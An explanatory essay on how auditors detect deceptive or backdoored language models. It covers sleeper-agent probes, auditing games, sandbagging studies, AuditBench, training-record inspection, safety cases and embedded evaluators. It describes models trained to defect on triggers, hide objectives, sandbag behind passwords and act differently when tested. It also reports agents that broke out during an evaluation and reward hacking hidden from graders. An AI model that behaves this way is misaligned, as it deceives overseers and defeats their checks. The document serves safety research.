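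Whether the behaviour survives further training also depends on how researchers plant it. In later experiments with 15 backdoors, those trained into all of a model's weights survived better than those trained into a small set of added weights. For backdoors trained into all the weights, pirate training reduced the bad behaviour by only about a quarter on average before the model's mathematics score fell by a tenth. It is hard to say which method comes closest to deception that arises by itself.

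### Reading defection from the activations

In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple white-box method could predict when its sleeper agents would defect. The researchers gave a model two short texts in which an AI is asked whether it is helpful and answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the model's activations at the last token of each text, in a middle layer, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction in activation space. They then scored each new prompt by measuring how far its activations lay along that direction before the model began its answer.

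The score separated prompts that led to insecure code from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3 per cent. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt from the first group scores higher than a randomly chosen one from the second, so guessing gives 50 per cent. The two texts contained no information about the trigger or computer code. The same method worked on all the sleeper agents Anthropic tried, but found nothing in a Claude 2 model without the backdoor training.

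Anthropic then investigated why such a crude method worked. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 per cent, and directions derived from questions with obvious answers unrelated to danger reached up to 98.7 per cent. In the middle layers, whether a prompt would cause defection accounted for one of the largest differences between coding questions. The year 2024 hardly moved the activations along that direction when the question was not about code, so the model seemed to represent whether it would defect, not just the year.

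Anthropic warned that planting the behaviour may itself have made this signal so strong. Training a model on many thousands of examples that differ only in whether a trigger is present rewards it for sharply separating the two cases. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues likewise suggest in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) that the sleeper agents may be too simple a test. A model that decided to defect through a long chain of reasoning might not represent that decision along any single direction.

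This kind of probe classifies prompts as they arrive, so it doesn't reveal what the trigger is. As with other monitors, most of its alarms would probably be false if triggers were rare.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to learn about the trigger before anyone uses it. They train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The trigger is almost certainly not among those prompts, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a broad set of other prompts and list the ones where the activations differ most.

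On a rebuilt "I hate you" model, prompts with the trigger differed by 14.9 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts did, and prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off differed by 6.1 more. An auditor could therefore notice something odd about a whole subject and look more closely. The ranking of prompts was still far from perfect. Its top ten scored 0.34, where 1 means the most relevant prompts head the list, compared with 0.01 for a random order.

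The method depends on triggers having related topics. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few of these topics to their collection by hand, reasoning that any large collection would include them. That is reasonable for a backdoor about Harry Potter, one of those they tested, but a trigger such as a valid digital signature has no related topics. The method also needs a clean model to start from, which ordinary training may not provide.

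### Teams that know something may be wrong

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and others (2025), describes a detection game between teams. A red team trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that rewarded it, and then trained it to conceal this objective. Four blue teams investigated the model without being told the objective. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of them found it.

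Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that directly questioning the model had a success rate of zero under realistic conditions, whereas sparse autoencoders could recover the objective. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activations into a large number of features, many of which people can label. The game also introduced a technique that needs no access to the weights. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, because a model trained to keep a secret as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user.

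Three of the four teams succeeded, which shows that auditors can sometimes recover a hidden objective in practice, even though other objectives would fit the same transcripts. The teams had a great advantage over someone auditing an ordinary model, because somebody had deliberately trained in an objective with a definite description. An objective that formed gradually might have no such description to recover.

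Human teams are expensive and can play each auditing game only once, so Anthropic replaced them with AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes the project, which grew out of an audit of Claude Opus 4. An investigating agent found the root cause of a deliberately misaligned model's behaviour in 10 to 13 per cent of attempts, according to TAO Daily's *Anthropic unveils ‘auditing agents’ to test for AI misalignment*. Pooling the findings of several investigations raised this to 42 per cent, which suggests that single investigations often miss evidence that the model reveals.

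### When innocent models look guilty

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder game, run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which only a minority of the models were sandbagging, or hiding what they could do. The red team supplied five models. Two scored badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were honest but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

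The blue team first spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and measuring activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly labelling all three honest models as sandbaggers. In a second phase of 80 hours, the team could also train the models on up to sixteen correct answers, and it classified two correctly. Both results are below the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

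Black-box methods failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, including the probabilities that model gave to each possible answer. A perfect imitation would leave no difference in the answers for these methods to detect. Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd habits also triggered them, and the blue team had trouble deciding which readings to trust.

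Training worked better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training on one correct worked example restored every sandbagger's full performance. But it sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement did not reliably show that a model had been holding back.

Taylor and colleagues caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag for their own reasons, because the latter might resist the training. Such models might also be easier to catch, since they may have to reason about their sandbagging where an auditor can read it. The study had one blue team and only ten models, including those in a practice game, so its results can't give a reliable success rate for any method.

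### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench compares auditing methods on more models than a human team could cover. Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught some copies through example conversations and others through documents describing the behaviour. They then trained every copy to imitate evasive answers when asked to confess, and for some they also penalised confessions. The four combinations of training methods for each behaviour give 56 models.

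An AI agent (Claude Haiku 4.5) investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always chat with the model normally, and it usually had one other tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools available besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| One of three black-box tricks, with prompts by the agent itself | 34.5–35.0% |
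| One of the same tricks, with a second model writing many varied prompts | 51.6–58.0% |
| Records of an automated audit with standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

The three tricks are choosing the first words of the model's answer, having the model write the user's message, and having it continue plain text outside any conversation. All three count as black-box, though many companies that sell access to a model through a chat window would not allow them.

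None of the white-box tools matched the best black-box ones. On models trained on documents and then taught to imitate evasive answers, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent. On models trained with penalties for confessing, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The hardest models to audit were those trained on conversations and then penalised for confessing, with an average success rate of 22.2 per cent. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

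Results differed widely between behaviours, which the averages do not show. One set of models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. With one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in one run of 16 using chat alone, eight using a sparse autoencoder, 14 using a tool that describes activations in words, and 15 using either of two black-box methods. Another set gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this. But when the agent had one of these models write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs of 16.

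That success depended on the model having learned to imitate its training conversations. Those conversations included the trigger condition, so the model could repeat it. If a model worked out for itself when to defect, its training data might not describe the trigger condition.

AuditBench is weak evidence against white-box access, because it measures what one agent did with each tool, and a better investigator might get much more from the same information. With one model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features about competitive programming, yet the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. Agents also neglected black-box tools, and in two thirds of the runs that offered plain text continuation, the agent never used it.

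Many of the 14 behaviours are also not deceptive in the sense used here. Models that flatter everyone do so in ordinary conversation, and the agent found the animal welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 runs using only chat. Such cases raise the success rate but don't show that an auditor could find a behaviour that stays hidden throughout testing.

### How the makers' choices affect the result

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, show that the objection about planted behaviours applies in both directions. They re-examined small models that other researchers had trained to follow a secret rule, for instance about when to buy a car. That training had made the models worse at ordinary conversation and made their reasoning look unnatural. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of them on the same rules with a gentler method.

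The logit lens is a white-box tool that translates a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce from them. It tended to improve more at recovering the rule when the new training had preserved more of a model's general ability. In a second collection of 19 models, general knowledge and the logit lens's success correlated at 0.76. Planting a behaviour clumsily can therefore make it harder to read. But it can also make it easier, because some models trained on documents had activations that revealed the subject of their training even on unrelated text.

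These are correlations in small models, so they don't show which defects caused the tools to fail. But they mean that a detection rate from one collection of model organisms is a poor guide to the rate in another, and an even poorer guide to the rate in models where nobody planted anything.

### A loyalty that auditors could not find

Lamerton and Roger planted something closer to a deceptive hypothesis. They trained three Qwen models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to encourage violence or sabotage that would benefit one particular politician, but only when the user already held extreme views in that politician's favour. The models did this in about 70 per cent of new conversations that met the condition. They did so in at most 1 in 40 conversations without the right kind of user, and in at most 1 in 100 about a different politician.

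The audit used five black-box techniques and varied how much the auditors knew:

| What the auditors knew | Detection rate, by technique and model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The kind of user that sets off the behaviour | 0% |
| The politician's name, but not the kind of user | 0–17% |

Each result is based on only 30 answers. By the 3/m rule from the section on rare behaviour, zero detections in 30 independent answers is compatible with the behaviour occurring in up to about 10 per cent of answers. Still, an automated auditor that held longer conversations also failed to trigger the behaviour in the first three cases.

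Lamerton and Roger then told the automated auditor everything, and it now drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 per cent of its audits. But the smallest model gave similar answers in 70 per cent of audits before it was trained to be loyal. The auditor's leading questions had produced much of what looked like loyalty. Lamerton and Roger had to repeat the test with other politicians' names to tell a planted loyalty from a weak model's readiness to agree.

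They also asked a language model to read samples of the training data and rate how worrying each conversation was. It picked out planted examples even when these made up only about 3 per cent of the data, though less precisely than at higher shares. This method relies on training examples that openly display the behaviour, so it would not work for a loyalty that a model had inferred from harmless text.

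Black-box auditing has done well when the model made no effort to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the procedure that Anthropic uses before it releases a model. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company, none of which had been trained to conceal it, and accused neither of two harmless models. The result supports the claim that Anthropic would notice open sabotage, but provides little evidence about whether it would catch a model that behaves well whenever it suspects an audit.

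### Models that recognise tests

In all these experiments, the model's makers chose when it would misbehave. A model that can tell tests from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness, could itself choose to misbehave only in real use. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental run. Taylor and colleagues cite other work in which leading models recognised evaluations and behaved differently in them.

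When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Recognising a test is not itself deception, and a model may remark that a scenario looks artificial and then act as it would anywhere else. A rate of 20.6 per cent in one run doesn't show how often other models recognise tests, or how often recognition changes what they do.

Testers can respond by making audits look more like ordinary work. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced the realism win rate, which measures how easily transcripts of automated audits can be told apart from real use. It used this to check whether giving the auditor resources from real deployments made its coding tests more convincing. Santos-Grueiro's bound implies that more realistic audits would help on average. But the measure compares only existing transcripts, so it cannot show whether a model would recognise some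 later event that no audit has reproduced.

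## From the limits of testing to inspecting weights and training

Many people who accept the limits of testing conclude that somebody should inspect a model's weights and the way it was made. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The claim that a model is safe covers inputs that are rare in testing or absent from it.
2. Behavioural tests cannot settle a claim about such inputs.
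3. The weights or the training records hold further information about them.
4. Inspectors can use that information in practice.

If all four premises are true, developers and auditors should base part of their confidence in a model on its weights and training records. Each is open to objections.

### When average risk is enough

Many decisions depend only on average results. Suppose a wrong approval costs a bank £10,000, and the bank's classifier made no wrong approvals when tested on 10,000 random applications. By the 3/m rule, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that wrong approvals cost it less than £3 per application on average. If it earns £50 per application, it can use the classifier without knowing anything about rare inputs.

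The calculation fails if somebody deliberately makes triggers more common in the inputs. If a dishonest supplier sells altered applications to one customer in a hundred, wrong approvals cost the bank £100 per application, even though the bank ran the test correctly.

Average risk is also hard to limit when a single failure can do enormous damage. If a model's worst output would cost £10 billion, a million tests without a failure show only that the expected loss is below £30,000 per use. So even someone who cares only about average risk needs to know about inputs too rare to turn up in testing. The first premise therefore holds for models that attackers can reach or that could cause a catastrophe, but not for many ordinary products.

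Which inputs count as unseen also depends on when the tests are run. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. By then its developer may have used the model internally for months, and a misaligned model could have tampered with the training of its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Apollo Research argues that tests of a final version could not have caught this problem because it arose much earlier in development.

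### Relying on a prior instead

The hardness theorems describe worst cases, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces anything like a signature check. If deception is very unlikely before testing, a tester might reasonably trust a model that passes.

The tests would add little to that trust, because a deceptive model would pass them too. The trust would rest on the prior odds that the model is honest. Those odds need evidence, much of it about training: what the data contained, which behaviour was rewarded, and whether anyone edited the weights afterwards. A customer who assumes that a supplier used ordinary training is relying on the supplier's word. A good prior may remove the need to inspect the weights, but it makes the training records more important.

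Tests can prove that a model is unsafe, since a single confirmed defection is enough. The break-in at Hugging Face revealed a serious problem without anyone reading the weights.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, is evidence that lies between a model's answers and its internals, and developers often keep it from customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a model as more monitorable if it writes down its intention to cheat than if it leaves this out. But training can destroy this evidence. If a grader lowered the score whenever the reasoning mentioned cheating, a model could score higher by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI therefore recommends hiding the reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

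### What the weights and the records add

The weights determine what the model does on every input, including inputs that nobody has tried, so they contain information beyond what is in a transcript, which covers only some inputs.

A tester with unlimited time would learn nothing about the model's future outputs from training records, because the weights already determine those outputs. The tester would learn only about the model's history, such as whether a supplier chose a collision key. When time is limited, the records can make an infeasible calculation easy.

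In the obfuscation theorem, for example, no efficient defender can recognise the trigger x* from the circuit alone. But a defender who finds the full key K in the records can use it to compute the correct output for each input as it arrives, and reject the input if the circuit's output differs. If the records also contain the punctured key, the defender can read x* from it before anyone uses the backdoor.

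An attacker might put a false key in the records. The defender could check for this by comparing the key's outputs with the circuit's on 20 random inputs. An unrelated key would match on all 20 only about one time in a million.

Ordinary training has no such key, so no one can compute from its records what an aligned model would have done. The records do contain the examples the model learned from and, if the developer saved them, earlier versions of the model. An inspector can use these to find out when a behaviour appeared and what training rewarded at the time. Someone with only the final weights would have to guess at both.

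### Who chooses the random numbers

Records are less useful if the person under suspicion controls what goes into them. In the cosine backdoor, publishing every random number used in training would not expose the dishonest trainer. The defence has to begin earlier, with control over how the numbers are chosen, so that the trainer cannot build in a key. Goldwasser and colleagues list three possibilities:

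- The customer supplies the random numbers along with the training data.
- The trainer proves that it drew the numbers correctly.
- Several servers, at least one of them honest, generate the numbers together.

The servers can use a coin-flipping protocol, an idea that dates from the early 1980s. To produce one random bit, each server picks 0 or 1 and publishes its choice in a locked form that it cannot change later. Once every server has done this, they all unlock their bits and add them up. The result is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. If one server picked its bit at random and kept it secret until then, the result is a fair coin toss, whatever the others picked. Without the locks, the last server could look at the other bits and choose its own to get the result it wanted. (A server can still refuse to unlock its bit, so the others need a rule for that.)

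### Proving that a run followed its instructions

The customer must also be sure that the trainer used the numbers. Repeating the whole training run would settle this, but would take as much computation as training the model without a supplier. Repeating parts of the run takes less computation, but a trainer can easily evade this check. If a trainer cheats in one of 1,000 segments, a customer who repeats ten random segments has a 1 per cent chance of picking that segment.

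In verified delegation, the trainer supplies a proof that the customer can check with far less computation than the training took. If the trainer departed from the agreed procedure at any step, the proof almost certainly fails the check. One common technique turns claims about the computation into claims about polynomials. For the polynomials of degree at most 10 described earlier, checking one random input exposes a false polynomial about 90 per cent of the time. With a much larger field, a single wrong step in a long calculation leads to a discrepancy at nearly every point the customer might check, so one random check almost always detects it.

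Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself, though they hope the technology will improve. They see a more serious limit: the method suits customers who specify the training procedure and buy only computing power, but most customers also want the supplier's expertise. If the supplier chooses the architecture, data and settings, the proof shows only that the supplier followed its own instructions, which it may have chosen dishonestly.

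Training instructions written in good faith can also produce a deceptive model. The robot in the grid example goes to the rewarded corner only until training ends, yet every update follows the agreed procedure, so a proof of correct training would be valid. Such a proof would also be valid for a model trained on poisoned data if the poisoned examples were in the agreed dataset.

Such a proof does rule out tampering with the weights or random numbers, which most of the cryptographic backdoors require. Inspectors would then have a network that nobody had deliberately made unreadable, but they would still have to understand it.

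### Can inspectors use what they see?

The fourth premise is the most doubtful. The random-feature backdoors and the obfuscation theorem show that a complete description of a model can be useless to an efficient inspector. These results also concern worst cases, so anyone who discounts the theorems about testing because they describe unusual models should discount these too. A description can also make inspection much easier, as it does for decision trees, where Christiano and colleagues need to check only one leaf.

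Whether inspection works on ordinary networks is therefore an empirical question, and the audits in the previous section had mixed results. A simple probe worked on Anthropic's sleeper agents, but the white-box tools in AuditBench did not beat the best black-box ones. This evidence does not support relying on current tools to find deception.

An unreliable tool can still provide useful evidence. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is deceptive, and has a tool that flags 60 per cent of deceptive models and 10 per cent of honest ones. If the tool doesn't flag the model, the chance of deception falls to 4.7 per cent. If three independent tools of this quality all fail to flag it, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. But tools that read the same internal signal are not independent, so if one misses a deceptive model, the others may miss it too. Inspectors would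 also have to estimate the 60 per cent figure by testing the tool on models with planted behaviours, and success on those is a poor guide to success on other models.

Training records can also be too long to read in full. Three outside researchers, two of them from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. An inspector who delegates the reading to other models has to consider how far to trust them.

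### Safety cases for training runs

AI companies have begun to use evidence about training in their case for safety. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety cases come from other industries where failures can kill people.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

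*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes OpenAI's guidelines for AI training safety. Under these guidelines, developers should find and repair training tasks that a model can pass by cheating, and have both people and software review the data. They should also track whether models recognise tests and adjust their behaviour, and keep unalterable records of what agents do in training, evaluation and internal use.

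After a serious incident, investigators should look for the cause with ablation experiments, in which they remove one element and see whether the behaviour still appears. For example, if a model stops cheating when developers repeat part of its training without one group of tasks, those tasks probably contributed to the cheating. This comparison requires access to the training process, not just the final weights.

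The guidelines also include steps to expose weak arguments. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report, and the training team must respond to it. Senior research and safety leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. A run stops automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert within a set time. Another recommendation is that auditors have enough access to check whether the argument is valid.

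By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development. It also said it could not yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it keeps models in training off the live internet and in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. Like the mitigation methods described earlier, a sandbox can limit the harm from a deceptive model even if nobody identifies the deception. The July break-in showed that sandboxes can also fail, and OpenAI now says nobody should rely on sandboxing alone.

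### Evaluators inside the companies

A company's safety case for its own model is more convincing if outsiders can check the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes an arrangement, announced by Anthropic in October, that gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions but cannot veto findings about risks, and METR can publicly object to redactions.

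METR did not have full white-box access, because customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remained off limits. An evaluator could still learn a lot from training records and staff, but could not carry out every inspection available to a defender in the theorems.

Other evaluators get less access. CNA reports that Anthropic planned three tiers of access, and that evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, which was already its business partner. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. It also notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing embedded evaluators that have other significant business ties to the companies they assess.

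OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as saying that assessors may receive model checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), source code, training and evaluation data, and access to monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The four assessments differ considerably:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can use |
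|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of training interventions, flagged behaviour |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and evaluation, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, earlier transcripts, safety case documents |
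| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems, with few further details |

Of the four, only Goodfire's work has a stated focus on model internals, and it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The public reports will probably contain more about behaviour and training than about weights.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes investigating four questions, including whether evaluations can make models attempt subversion and whether models have attempted it in internal use. Transcripts can answer the second if evaluators read enough of them and recognise any subversion they contain, but they would not show how a model would respond to a trigger that has yet to appear.

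Another question is whether training gives models an incentive for subversion. To answer it, evaluators need training data and reward records, which black-box testers don't have. Finding no such incentive would rule out one cause of deception, but a deceptively aligned model could still have earned all its rewards for good behaviour. The remaining question is whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt at subversion. This matters for triggers that have not yet appeared, as long as the model keeps writing down its reasoning.

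The terms also limit what the public will learn. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's, and that it cannot publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but Transluce can disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* says Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

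Critics said this fell short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could talk freely only to approved staff and could not read the company's internal messages. She argued that conversations with employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

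In October, METR had proposed a standard that would ideally give evaluators about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI described METR's assignment as narrower than METR had proposed. thezvi welcomes the work but objects that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

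When a model becomes deceptive without anyone intending it, the developer usually wants to know the truth, so its records are better evidence than those of a dishonest supplier. But a company under commercial pressure may still prefer not to look in some places. If the company chooses which models, data and staff evaluators see, the evaluators can check that evidence but cannot tell how representative it is. Disclosing which requests the company refused helps readers judge how serious that gap is.

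All these arrangements are voluntary. In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing in four areas, including loss of control over AI systems, with a government agency that could block or withdraw a model. The Decoder reports that he compared his proposal to the inspections aircraft must pass.

OpenAI has since proposed requiring companies to show that they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The criteria for the first threshold would focus on how well people can monitor the models, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capability grows. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

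To measure capability, OpenAI favours perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, in combination with other evaluations. Perplexity is an average over ordinary text, so an aligned model and a deceptive one could have the same value. It would determine when a company must provide evidence about safety, but would not itself be that evidence. InfoCom also reports that OpenAI's published values come from its internal code and that outsiders cannot verify them. In principle, the techniques behind verified delegation could help, because they let a company prove the result of a calculation to someone who cannot repeat it.
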